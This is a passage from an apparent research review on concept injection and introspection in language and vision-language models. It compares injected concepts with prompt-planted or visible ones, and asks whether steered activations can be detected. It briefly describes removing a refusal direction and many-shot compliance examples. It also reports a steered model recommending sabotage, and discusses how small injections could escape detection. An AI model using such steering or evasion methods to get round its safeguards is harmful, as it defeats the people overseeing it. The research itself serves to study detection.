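Much like Claude, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reported very few injections in normal trials and a fair share in injected ones, although Qwen did so only with the single-instruction wording. Singh and colleagues remark that, if this counted as introspection, Llama-3.1-70B would be substantially better at it than the Claude model Lindsey tested. But Llama and Qwen also labelled prompt-driven trials as injections.

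The other three models gave these rates of reporting an injection:

| Model | Normal trials | Injected trials | Prompt-driven trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the prompt planted the concept as when a vector did. It had no false positives in normal trials, so it would have looked like a cautious but reliable detector if Singh and colleagues had left out the prompt-driven condition.

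Gemma's 10.9 percent is low compared with the 38 percent in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. The standard deviation across concepts was 24 points, so a few concepts must account for much of the average. The list's many abstract nouns, such as vagueness, patience and friendship, may have lowered the rate, since Gemma never reported some abstract concepts in the earlier study either. Having to start with a number may also have lowered it, since Thompson and colleagues found that untrained Gemma reports fewer injections when it can't go on to describe the thought.

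The wording of the question may cause some of the mislabelling. The researcher claims to inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, and a model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about olives could take those sentences to be the injection. The prompt mentions patterns in neural activity, which should count against this reading. But when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked a Qwen model about a change to its weights, it readily confirmed one that had never happened, so models may not attend closely to how a question describes the intervention. Offering "prompt manipulation" as a separate answer removes most of this ambiguity.

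### When the model can also blame the prompt

When given three possible answers, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often. Qwen-3-32B mostly answered "control" regardless of the trial type. Gemma-3-27B could not distinguish the two interventions either.

These results are for the single-instruction wording. The conversational wording gave a different pattern in Llama-3.1-70B, and the rates show where it goes wrong:

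| Model | Actual trial | Answers "control" | Answers "injection" | Answers "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | normal | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | injected | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | prompt-driven | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | normal | 43.0% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | injected | 39.6% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | prompt-driven | 32.2% | 30.1% | 34.8% |

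Llama-3.1-70B reported some kind of intervention in 78 percent of injected trials and 34 percent of normal ones, so the injection clearly affected its answer. It then attributed the injection to the prompt almost as often as to the researcher's vector. Injected content thus passed for context-derived content in more than a third of trials, at a setting chosen because the model did well there. (As Ou found, reasoning models can even take an injected topic for the user's own request.)

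Slight evidence suggests that Llama-3.1-70B had some information about the source. If it had detected only that something was unusual, the split between "injection" and "prompt" in its reports should have been the same in every type of trial. Instead, "injection" made up 52 percent of these reports in injected trials, 38 percent in prompt-driven trials and 34 percent in normal ones. The difference is modest, and the rates in injected trials varied by about 14 points between concepts, so it may not hold for another list of concepts.

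Llama-3.1-70B also answered "control" in 55 percent of prompt-driven trials, right after reading 20 sentences that told it to talk about one thing. The evidence was in the text, so these errors are not failures of introspection. Someone who saw only the text could identify every prompt-driven trial and guess between the other two kinds, which would give 67 percent accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 45 percent. It evidently had trouble applying the three labels even when it didn't need to know anything about its activations, so its mistakes on injected trials are weaker evidence about what it can detect in them.

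Qwen2.5-72B answered "control" in every normal and prompt-driven trial and in 91 percent of injected ones. Because it so rarely reported anything, these trials cannot show whether it would confuse injected concepts with prompted ones. The same model detected injections well when given the introspection document of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, which shows how much detection depends on the prompt.

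### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for calling a report introspective in the strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means that the correct answer depends on the model's internal state and that nobody could recover it from the input alone. In terms of mutual information, with t for the text, h(t) for the activations and y for the correct answer,

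I(t; y) is low and I(h(t); y) is high

The injected-thought experiment meets this condition by design. If half the trials contain an injection and the text is the same in every trial, all of the 1 bit of information about whether a trial contains an injection is in the activations and none is in the text.

Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested self-monitoring by asking models to predict labels that recorded how strongly a belief showed in their own layers. On a balanced version where guessing gives 33 percent, Llama-3-70B was right 39 to 47 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues later trained simple classifiers that saw only the names in the question, before any layer had processed them in context, and these were right 49 to 54 percent of the time. A model could therefore do well on this test by learning from the names, without monitoring its own layers.

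Privileged access is necessary for introspection but not enough, because every answer a language model gives depends on its hidden states. A model that labels a film review as positive computes the label from its activations, and nobody takes this as introspection on its representation of sentiment. Introspection also requires second-order computation, in which the model represents something about another of its own states or processes. Singh and colleagues expect such a process to use separable circuits and to fail in distinctive ways, such as attaching the wrong confidence to a correct answer.

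They name three kinds of evidence that would support the claim that a model represents its own processing as abnormal. The representation should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Later parts of the network should use it as information about the model's own processing, for example to hedge an answer. It should also be possible to tell what the representation is about from the cue that triggers it. A strip of two metals bends reliably with temperature, but calling it a representation explains nothing more unless some system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

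As Singh and colleagues state explicitly, the three-answer test does not measure second-order computation. A model might monitor the content of its states without knowing where that content came from. Another model might name the source correctly because it had learned to recognize some sign of injected vectors, without representing its own states.

### Whether noticing a change is already introspection

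Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly and introspecting are not mutually exclusive. They say that, under Lindsey's criteria, a model that detects an internal change has introspective access if the change causes the report, the influence stays internal, and the report is not a direct translation of the change into words. Their task meets the first two criteria by keeping the text fixed and scoring only the first token of the answer. For the third, they cite the gate heads, which can suppress a report even when the router heads carry the injection's location, so the injection does not translate directly into an answer.

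*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also treats anomaly detection as the positive finding. Its controls and circuit analysis count against two shallower explanations, a general push towards "yes" and a pretext for mentioning the concept. Singh and colleagues reply that the circuit could still be a first-order detector. They also note that the trained vector greatly raised Gemma's detection while leaving most of the underlying computation intact, which suggests that reports depend heavily on a reporting threshold set by later training.

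Much of this dispute is about what "introspection" should mean, and the two sides' results are compatible. The circuit studies give good evidence that an internal change can reach the answer through intermediate steps. But ordinary classification also uses intermediate steps, so the gate heads do not show that a model represents its own state as a state. The prompt-driven trials show that in several open models, a report of an injection is poor evidence that one occurred. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that the models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach models to distinguish injected concepts from those planted by the prompt.

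Random vectors did not produce reports in Zou and colleagues' experiment, which is a problem for both sides. The result counts against a general alarm for unusual states. By the standard Singh and colleagues propose, it also counts against a representation of "my processing is abnormal", which ought to cover random disturbances. A detector tuned to directions that the model normally uses for concepts would fit the results better. It could respond to olives whether the concept came from a vector or an insistent prompt, which would explain the confusion in the two-answer test, but no one has checked whether the same heads or gate features respond in both cases.

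### Layers, vectors and positions the design leaves open

Singh and colleagues report answers about the source only at each model's best setting, so they do not show how the confusion changes with depth. It may be greatest at low layers. A concept injected at layer 2 of 80 passes through almost the whole network, as a written word does, so it is missing from only a few earlier layers, and that absence is what could reveal an injection. A concept injected two-thirds of the way up is missing from many more. The search for the best setting included layers that high in Llama-3.1-70B, though perhaps at too low a strength, but stopped just below the middle of Qwen-3-32B. Repeating the three-answer question at every layer, with the strength set relative to the activations, would show whether later injections are easier to tell from text.

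Injecting at low layers also raises the problem of yes-bias, which Hahami and colleagues found with early injections in Llama-3.1-8B. Singh and colleagues' main comparison didn't include unrelated questions under the same injections, so it can't show how much of the detection is specific rather than yes-bias. Results from other models can't replace this control, because the difference in responses to injection and factual questions varied widely across the models in *Introspection or entropy?*.

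The way the vector is constructed may shift the model's answers in the same direction as the choice of layer. An activation recorded at the word "olives" in an early layer probably still encodes much about the token itself and little about any plan to discuss olives. Adding it to the tokens of a question may be almost like adding the word to the question's text. A vector recorded just before a reply might lead to fewer "prompt" answers and perhaps more claims that the thought was the model's own, but the three-answer test did not include the model's own intention as an option.

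The position of the concept also differs between the two conditions. The 20 sentences come before the explanation of the experiment, while the vector covers the question at the end. A model that could locate a disturbance might use this difference to infer the source, but the tested models made little use of it, if they could detect it at all. Moving the sentences to just before the question, or the vector to the start of the message, would show whether position affects which label the model chooses.

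## Injection at image tokens and at answer tokens

In a vision-language model, a concept can come from an image as well as from the text prompt or an injection. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested whether such models can distinguish an injected concept from what an image shows. They chose the image and the concept independently, and injected the concept at either the image tokens or the answer tokens.

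### Three fields to fill in

The prompt comes after the image. In it, a researcher claims to be able to inject "thoughts", explains that some trials have none, and adds that an injected thought is separate from the image. The model then has to fill in three fields and write nothing else:

| Field | What the model writes | Correct answer for a grey image and an injected "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| SEEN | one word for the main object in the image, or "nothing" | nothing |
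| INJECTED | yes or no | yes |
| THOUGHT | one word for the injected thought, or "none" | dog |

A thought report is correct only if the model gives the right answers under INJECTED and THOUGHT and does not name the concept under SEEN. This joint score falls if the model misses the injection, misnames the concept or claims to see it, so readers need the separate rates to tell these errors apart.

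The 150 concepts are all easy to picture, such as harps and hedgehogs. A word counts as a match if a small text-embedding model places it closer to the injected concept than to any of the other 149. This is lenient (it accepts "loyalty" for "dog"), but requiring the exact word lowers the main result by only about three percentage points.

The researchers built the text vectors using Lindsey's "Tell me about bread" method. They added these vectors at the few tokens that open the model's reply and at every token it then generated. For injection at the image tokens, they mainly used visual vectors, which they built from the model's activations on a picture of the concept.

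### A text vector during the answer

Gemma-3-27B did best with injections at layer 37 of 62 and a relative strength of 0.2. With a grey image, it reported an injection in 44.7 percent of trials and gave a correct thought report in 34.7 percent. It listed the injected concept as seen in 22.7 percent. In 972 trials without an injection, it reported one only three times. The researchers chose the layer and strength using 50 of the concepts, but the rate of correct thought reports was nearly the same for the other 100, at 33 percent.

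To check whether the vector had simply pushed its word into whatever answer came next, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues kept the injection but asked only for the main object and the first word that came to mind. Gemma wrote the exact word for the concept in 3.3 percent of these trials, compared with 31.3 percent when they asked about injected thoughts. The vector alone therefore rarely forces the concept into the reply, and asking about injected thoughts brings it out. Injection also never turned a "no" into a "yes" on 100 factual questions, although confident answers like these could hide a smaller push towards "yes".

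### Reports of seeing rise with strength

At a relative strength of 0.1, Gemma usually missed the injection and never listed the concept as seen. It listed the concept as seen in 22.7 percent of trials at 0.2 and 51 percent at 0.4. The layer, tokens and type of vector stayed the same, so strength alone can change the reported source. This effect of strength resembles Claude's reply about dust and the human experiments on imagined patterns.

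Gemma's replies can lose the required format at 0.4, but garbled replies would lower the 51 percent, since only a readable reply can name a seen object. A more serious concern is that stronger vectors also make the model use their word more often in ordinary text. When the researchers asked for captions of photographs, the same increase from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the share of captions mentioning the injected concept from 5 to 42 percent. Some answers under SEEN may therefore show only that the vector made the model put its word in the first blank.

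These measurements also help compare injection strengths across studies. At layer 37, activations at the answer tokens have an average length of about 51,600. The typical injection in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* had a length of 18,700 at the same layer, so its relative strength would be about 0.36. This is close to the strength at which Gemma listed the concept as a seen object in half of the trials, but that paper gave the model no picture and no field for seen objects.

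Starting the injection earlier had the opposite effect from strengthening it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues kept the text vector, layer and strength the same but began at the blank line before the answer instructions, as Lindsey had done, so the vector covered 60 more tokens. Gemma listed the concept as seen in 6.0 percent of trials, down from 22.7 percent, while correct thought reports fell only to 28.0 percent. At layer 33, the earlier start also reduced reports of seeing, from 24.7 to 15.3 percent, and raised correct thought reports from 8.0 to 18.7 percent. Perhaps the model is less likely to attribute a concept to the picture if the concept is already present in the text about injected thoughts, but the researchers did not test this.

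### A visual vector at the image tokens

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that image tokens in Gemma 3 can attend to one another in both directions but not to a question that follows the image. The question therefore cannot change the content of the image tokens, but the question and answer tokens can attend to anything a researcher has added to the image.

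These are the main results for Gemma-3-27B with a grey image. The image tokens enter the language model at layer 0, after a separate network, the vision encoder, has processed the image.

| Where the vector enters | Vector | Layer | Relative strength | Lists the concept as seen | Reports an injection | Correct thought report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vision encoder | visual | 26 | 1.0 | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |
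| image tokens | visual | 0 | 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| image tokens | visual | 5 | 0.4 | 62.0% | 0% | 0% |
| image tokens | visual | 21 | 0.2 | 46.7% | 0% | 0% |
| image tokens | random | 21 | 0.8 | 0% | 46.0% | – |
| answer tokens | text | 37 | 0.2 | 22.7% | 44.7% | 34.7% |

Visual vectors injected at the image tokens made Gemma say it saw things that weren't in the image, and it almost never reported an injection. The vectors worked from layer 5 to layer 21 and had no effect at layers 29 and 37. Injection into the vision encoder gave a similar result. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) had already shown that changing the vision encoder of another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, can change the text the model writes. Raising one encoder feature for pencils while the model was shown a white image turned its love poem into a poem about pencils.

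The failure at layer 0 may be specific to adding an object to an empty picture. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, changed the colours of objects in photographs at the same point, where the image enters the language model. For a direction a (the object's colour) and a direction b (the new colour), both of length 1, they applied this change to every image token:

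h ← h − (h · a)a + (h · a)b

The new colour replaces the old one in the same amount. With vectors made by averaging the activations on pictures of each colour, Gemma-3-12B reported the new colour in 95.7 percent of trials. A grey image contains no object to exchange, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried strengths only up to 0.4 at this point. Their model is also larger.

### Position, layer and vector change together

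The rows for image tokens and answer tokens differ in position, layer and type of vector, and some also differ in strength. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore caution against concluding from their table that position alone causes the different reports. Narrower comparisons suggest that position, layer and type of vector each matter.

At the answer tokens of layer 37, replacing the text vector with a visual one lowered correct thought reports from 34.7 to 4.7 percent. At layer 29, the rates were similar, at 5.3 percent for text vectors and 6.7 percent for visual ones. Visual vectors had no effect at the image tokens of layer 29, so token position matters even when the layer and vector type stay the same. The layer matters too, because visual vectors did work at the image tokens of layer 21.

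These comparisons do not settle what makes a concept look visible. When the visual vector failed to produce a correct thought report at the answer tokens of layer 37, Gemma may have missed the concept or listed it as seen, and the published joint score does not distinguish the two. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) asked 11 models to retrieve information from a particular input, such as the image, without injecting anything. The models used both the structure of the prompt and the content itself, and relied more on the content when images and text differed strongly. A vector made from pictures might therefore look visual to a model wherever a researcher adds it.

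### Text vectors at the image tokens

Injecting text vectors at the image tokens never made Gemma name the concept, either as seen or as a thought, at any layer or strength that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried. One likely reason is that the model represents a pictured dog and the word "dog" differently in the lower layers. The researchers found that a concept's visual vector was most similar to the same concept's text vector for only 4 percent of concepts at layer 13, compared with 33 percent at layer 37 and 67 percent at layer 53. The two types of vector therefore become similar only above the layers where an injection at the image tokens can affect the answer.

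The method used to make the text vectors may also be at fault. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, recorded text vectors from Gemma-3-4B at the tokens of the word itself, then adjusted an image until its representation matched the vector. Even at layer 1, GPT-5 could recognise more than half of the animals in the resulting images when told to expect an animal. They used the word's own tokens because an early layer has not yet carried much information about the word to later tokens, whereas Lindsey's method uses the last token of the prompt. In Gemma-3-27B, the raw vector from that last token is less than 2 percent as long as the activation at layer 21, compared with about 8 percent at layer 37. Scaling the vector up to a fixed relative strength also scales up anything in it unrelated to the word.

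However, recording at the word's own tokens does not always help. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) used LLaVA-Next-7B and took some of its text vectors from the names of the objects. Injected at the image tokens, these vectors did no better than random ones, while vectors from pictures changed what the model described.

Text vectors can work at image tokens in some models. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took a "red" direction from the text-only model that PaliGemma2-10B is built on and added it to PaliGemma2-10B's image tokens. The picture was yellow-orange, and as they increased the strength, the model's most likely answer changed to orange and then to red. Shifting a colour that is already in the picture may be easier than adding an object to a blank one, so the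 two results do not necessarily conflict.

The effect of vectors made from pictures also depends on how they are built. When Savietto and colleagues replaced their averaged vectors with directions from a trained classifier, their success rate at changing the reported colour fell from 95.7 to 3.7 percent in Gemma and from 84.7 to 3.7 percent in Qwen. A direction can therefore distinguish red pictures from blue ones without changing the colour the model reports.

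### Random directions at the image tokens

Gemma can detect a disturbance at the image tokens. At layer 21, it reported an injection in up to 46 percent of trials with a random direction. At early layers, strong text vectors led to reports about as often as random ones did (50 and 49 percent), so Gemma seems to have processed them as noise. In these trials, it often reported seeing a default object, such as a cat, and gave a related thought, such as "feline" or "curiosity".

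At the answer tokens, Gemma did not report any of 150 random directions. But these had a relative strength of 0.2, whereas the 46 percent at the image tokens came from a strength of 0.8, so the comparison doesn't show that random directions are easier to notice in an image. Much stronger random directions are also hard to test in the text. When the researchers extended a random direction at strength 0.2 over the 60 tokens before the answer, at most 2 percent of the replies kept the required format.

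The comparison between vectors injected at the image tokens is more informative. Gemma treated a visual vector at layer 21 as part of the picture in almost half of the trials, but often reported an injection when a strong random direction was added at the same tokens. Gemma can therefore report something unusual at the image tokens, so a general inability to do so doesn't explain its failure to report visual vectors.

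### A visible object suppresses the thought

The results so far come from trials with a grey image. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also showed Gemma a picture of one object while injecting the text vector for another at the answer tokens. The model usually named the visible object correctly. But at layer 37, it reported an injection in 15.3 percent of trials, down from 44.7 percent, and correct thought reports fell from 34.7 to 2.7 percent. With real photographs, correct thought reports fell similarly, from 41.7 to 1.9 percent for the concepts in that test.

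Injection at layer 33 was less effective with a grey image but lost less of its effect when the image showed an object. With an object present, Gemma still reported an injection in about 45 percent of trials, and in about 9 percent it named both the object and the injected concept in the right fields. One such reply listed a laptop as seen and an airplane as the thought.

When the picture showed the same concept that the researchers injected, Gemma nearly always listed the concept as seen. It also reported the concept as a thought in only about 1 percent of trials at layer 37 and 9 to 13 percent at layer 33, so an injection that agrees with the context usually goes unreported.

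To find out where the picture interferes, the researchers replaced a real picture's activations at all 256 image tokens with those from a grey image. Above the replacement layer, the text tokens could receive information only from the grey image, but they kept whatever they had already received from the real one.

| Layer where the grey image replaces the real one | Correct thought reports |
|---|---|
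| 5 | 32.7% |
| 15 | 33.3% |
| 25, 33 or 41 | 0.7–2.7% |
| no replacement | 2.7% |

Between layers 15 and 25, the text tokens therefore take in the information that suppresses the thought. This fits the finding that visual vectors fail when injected at the image tokens of layers 29 and 37, and it fits results from other models. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* that information about the whole image first moves to the question's tokens in the lower layers, and that the combined information reaches the last token in higher layers. Rajaram and colleagues found that deleting the image tokens after layer 12 of LLaVA-Next hardly affected the coherence of its descriptions, although a coherent description can still be wrong.

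Some evidence suggests that Gemma still takes information from the image after layer 25. When the replacement came at layer 25, 33 or 41, the model listed the injected concept as seen in 69 to 77 percent of trials, although it usually named the real object if the picture stayed in place. A replacement at layer 41 could not change this answer unless, above that layer, some text tokens still took information from the image. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that early processing establishes a visual context and the injection later supplies its content. If so, Gemma might detect by layer 25 that the picture contains an object but retrieve the object's identity later. A visual vector added to a grey image at layer 29 would then arrive after the model had processed the image as empty. Adding the same vector to a photograph would test this.

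A visible object also outweighs the effect Lindsey found with prefilled words. The researchers asked Gemma for the main object in a picture, prefilled a wrong answer, and asked whether it had intended that answer. Gemma rejected the wrong answer in 99 percent of trials. When the researchers first injected the concept matching the wrong answer, at layer 29 or 37 or at the image tokens, Gemma accepted the word in at most 1.3 percent of trials. Gemma could check the answer against the picture, whereas Claude had only a sentence that did not determine the right word.

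### How the prompt changes the reported source

The wording of the prompt changed the reported source as much as the strength of the injection did. These are the results with the same text vectors at layer 37, a strength of 0.2 and a grey image:

| Prompt | Reports an injection | Correct thought report | Lists the concept as seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 44.7% | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| adds that most trials have no injection | 26.0% | 20.7% | 24.7% |
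| omits that thoughts are separate from the image | – | 10.0% | 65% |
| asks for INJECTED first | 0% | 0% | 17.3% |
| adapts Lindsey's introduction | 0% | 0% | 52.0% |

Gemma's best result therefore depends on an explicit statement that thoughts and images are different things. Without that statement, the model usually places the injected concept in the picture, so it is doubtful that Gemma has a reliable internal sign of the source. Gemma can also mistake its response to an image for an injected thought. In another version, which described the task as an experiment on self-monitoring, it reported injected thoughts for 93 percent of the concept pictures when there was no injection. The thoughts it named were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple.

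Making Gemma write up to 11 tokens before the answer raised correct thought reports to only 0.7 percent, so having less time with the vector when asked for INJECTED first doesn't explain the failure. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore tested whether the concept was still available. They built a second direction from trials that all contained an injection, subtracting the average activation in those that leaned towards "no" from the average in those that leaned towards "yes". They recorded it at layer 45, the layer that also mattered most for detection in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, and added it there during the answer.

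With INJECTED first, this direction raised correct thought reports from zero to 38.7 percent, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images, so the concept had been available and the model had failed to report it. With the adapted version of Lindsey's introduction, the same direction led Gemma to report an injection in 39 percent of trials, but correct thought reports reached only 2.7 percent and the concept still appeared under SEEN in 49 percent. The direction made the model more likely to say yes but did not change where it placed the concept. Even where it helps, the direction is not a reliable remedy, because under the standard prompt it produced false alarms in 83 percent of trials without an injection.

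### Five other models

The researchers also tested five other models with text vectors at the answer tokens, choosing the best layer and strength for each. This table counts only exact words as correct, so that the thought reports can be compared with the control that asks for the first word that comes to mind.

| Model | Reports an injection, concept vector | Reports an injection, random direction | Correct thought report | Names the concept as the first word | Lists the concept as seen |
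|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 0% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0% | 0.7% | 21.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 21.3% | 5.3% | – | 48.7% |

Only Gemma named the concept more often when the question was about injected thoughts. (LLaVA did not follow the format of the control.) Qwen3-VL-8B reported more injections than Gemma but could hardly ever name the concept.

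InternVL and LLaVA seem to put the concept in whichever field is free. With an unrelated object in the picture, LLaVA's correct thought reports rose from 6.7 to 16.0 percent by the lenient measure, whereas Gemma's fell. InternVL reached up to 44 percent at one layer with an object in view, but it also reported an injection for 150 of 151 concept pictures when nothing had been injected. If the visible object already fills the SEEN field and the model readily reports an injection, the injected concept can end up under THOUGHT without any judgement about its source.

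### Captions that name absent objects

An injected concept can also appear in an ordinary description when the prompt never mentions thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs, and for each one they injected an object that the photograph did not contain. Without an injection, no caption mentioned the object. When they injected the object's visual vector at the image tokens in layer 21, at a relative strength of 0.2, 87 percent of captions mentioned it. When they injected its text vector at the answer tokens at the same strength, 5 percent did, though the two conditions again differ in layer and type of vector as well as position.

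Asking directly about the object would have missed most of these errors. When asked whether the photograph contained the absent object, Gemma said yes in 7 percent of trials without an injection and 12 to 19 percent with one. Unrelated concepts and random directions raised the rate by similar amounts. A model's general tendency to say yes or no can hide what it represents about an image. A small study of LLaVA-1.5-7B, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, found that the model claimed to see a lamp in all 39 photographs without one. When it had to choose between the absent object and the real one, it answered correctly in 75 of 78 trials. A forced choice might also better show what an injection has changed in Gemma.

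The added content can blend with the real picture. When Rajaram and colleagues steered LLaVA-Next towards "pizza" on a photograph of hay bales, the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting. In the LLaVA-1.5 study, swapping the directions for "dog" and "cat" at the prompt and image tokens made the model describe a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots. Replacing "car" with "plane" also added a sky that was not in the photograph. A reader would have to compare such descriptions with the photographs to notice the errors.

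## Sparse-autoencoder features, random directions and natural activations

Gemma can describe an injected dog as if it were in the photograph, but its activations may still differ from those that a photograph of a dog would produce. The model's report therefore doesn't show how closely the injected state resembles a natural one, meaning a state that some prompt or picture could produce. That resemblance limits how much evidence of the injection the model or an outside observer could find.

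### No prompt gives exactly the same activation

Mishra and colleagues treat a language model as a function from prompts to activations. A function is surjective if its outputs cover the whole target space. This one is not, because there are only countably many prompts. Their first theorem takes any two prompts s and s′, and any positions i and k in them. Let h̃ be an activation with a vector v added at every token, and h an activation without one. If the initial weights Θ and the vector v come from continuous distributions, such as the normal distribution, then

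P( h̃_i(s) = h_k(s′) ) = 0

The proof uses the squared distance between the two activations, g(Θ, v) = ‖h_k(s′) − h̃_i(s)‖², which is zero only if they are equal. In a network built from smooth functions, g is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of probability zero. Nikolaou and colleagues had proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so g is not zero everywhere when v = 0. The result also holds after any finite number of training steps.

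A vector extracted from the model depends on the same weights as the activations, so it is not an independent random draw. For mean differences, Mishra and colleagues therefore construct specific weights at which the activations differ, which again shows that g is not zero everywhere. Their proof needs at least two prompts on each side of the difference, prompts that vary in length, and no position where all the prompts on one side share a token. They consider these conditions realistic, but Lindsey's recipe doesn't meet two of them, because it uses only one prompt about bread and starts every prompt with "Tell me about".

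Requiring two prompts excludes a real exception, in which the injected activation matches a natural one. Suppose v is the last-token activation for "Tell me about bread" minus the one for "Tell me about chairs". Adding v at full strength to the last token of the second prompt gives exactly the activation of the first. Lindsey instead subtracts an average over 100 words. That average almost certainly equals no single prompt's activation, so an exact match is very unlikely. Even in the bread and chairs example, the match would not extend to later tokens, because they could still attend to the word "chairs".

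### Searching for a prompt that matches

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They steered each model in two ways, by removing its refusal direction and by adding a vector for an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

The main search tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and model.

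They then took the nearest token at each position, even though none matched. This usually recovered the original prompt, sometimes with a small error. One prompt asked how to get ahead in a career. The Llama model gave ordinary advice without steering and recommended sabotaging other people with it, but the nearest tokens to the steered activations still spelled out the career question. Increasing the steering strength did not bring the activations closer to other tokens. In these models, a steered activation therefore looks like the original text with something foreign added, rather than a different text. This fits Claude's ability to copy a sentence exactly while a concept vector is injected over it.

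The search assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original, and it tests at most 1.28 million continuations, while a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ ten-token prompts. Mishra and colleagues therefore also tried longer prompts, which placed up to 64 examples of the model complying with harmful requests before the real request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama began to comply, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. In another test, Llama copied a steered answer word for word and its activations still did not match, so the same output can come from quite different internal states.

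### Why a mismatch can go unnoticed

The theorem rules out only exact equality, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a steered activation can come to a natural one. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers store activations with limited precision. In the common bfloat16 format, adding less than about 0.2 percent to a number always rounds back to the original, so a small enough injection leaves the stored activation unchanged, even though it would produce a mismatch in exact arithmetic. However, the searches also found no match in a Llama model with weights compressed to four bits.

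Two runs of the same prompt may not produce identical activations, because processing several prompts together can change them slightly. Mishra and colleagues allowed for this in their search by accepting a token as a match when its distance was roughly ten times smaller than the next best token's. Any practical detector needs a similar tolerance and will miss injections that fall within it.

A component inside the model is further limited because it reads only part of the activation. An attention head that reduces several thousand numbers to 128 is unaffected by changes outside the directions it reads. An injection could therefore be large, and obvious to an outside observer, without affecting the heads that would have to respond to it.

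### Later layers pull activations back

The layers above an injection may also remove part of the trace. *Activation plateaus*, a post from October 2025, reports that when a researcher gradually moves an activation from one input's state to another's, the activations in later layers often change very little for most of the way, then switch suddenly.

These plateaus do not protect against every direction equally. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, pushed activations along directions built from contrasting prompts and along mixtures of two such directions. The single directions had more effect. To describe this, they split a push into amounts a₁, a₂ and so on along the model's features and relate its effect to

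size = (|a₁|ᵖ + |a₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

With perpendicular features and p = 2, this is ordinary length, so all pushes of equal length have the same effect. If p is larger, a push concentrated on one feature has more effect than one spread over many. For p = 4, a push of length 1 has size 1 along a single feature, 0.84 when split equally between two, and 0.32 when split among 100. This would help explain why models report concept vectors more readily than random vectors of the same length, because a random direction spreads over many features.

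Part of the correction may happen one layer after a change. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) rescaled what one layer adds to the stream and measured how the next layer responded. Normally the next layer partly opposes that contribution. Doubling the contribution increased the opposition, and removing the contribution made the next layer push in its direction instead. But the paper rescaled a layer's own output, so the next layer may respond differently to a vector from outside.

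Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the process more broadly in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They moved an activation x around a circle of constant length:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1, and u is a perpendicular direction, also of length 1. Finlayson and colleagues passed every point of the circle through one or more layers and measured how much its length grew and how far neighbouring points spread apart. Natural activations lay in regions they call basins, where length grew modestly and neighbouring points spread apart only slightly.

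Finlayson and colleagues compared natural activations with artificial ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. The artificial activations usually fell inside the same broad region as the natural ones, but at many layers their length shrank where a natural activation's would have grown. At the best layer, this difference alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth approached the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving them towards more natural states. It also fits the drift back towards normal that Hahami and colleagues saw after injections in Llama-3.1-8B.

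The signal-to-noise formula for injections uses only the mean and covariance of natural activations. A detector limited to those two statistics could not tell these artificial activations from natural ones, but the next layers process them differently. An outside observer may therefore detect injections better by also tracking how an activation changes over several layers, particularly the first few above the injection.

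### An injection that lands in another basin

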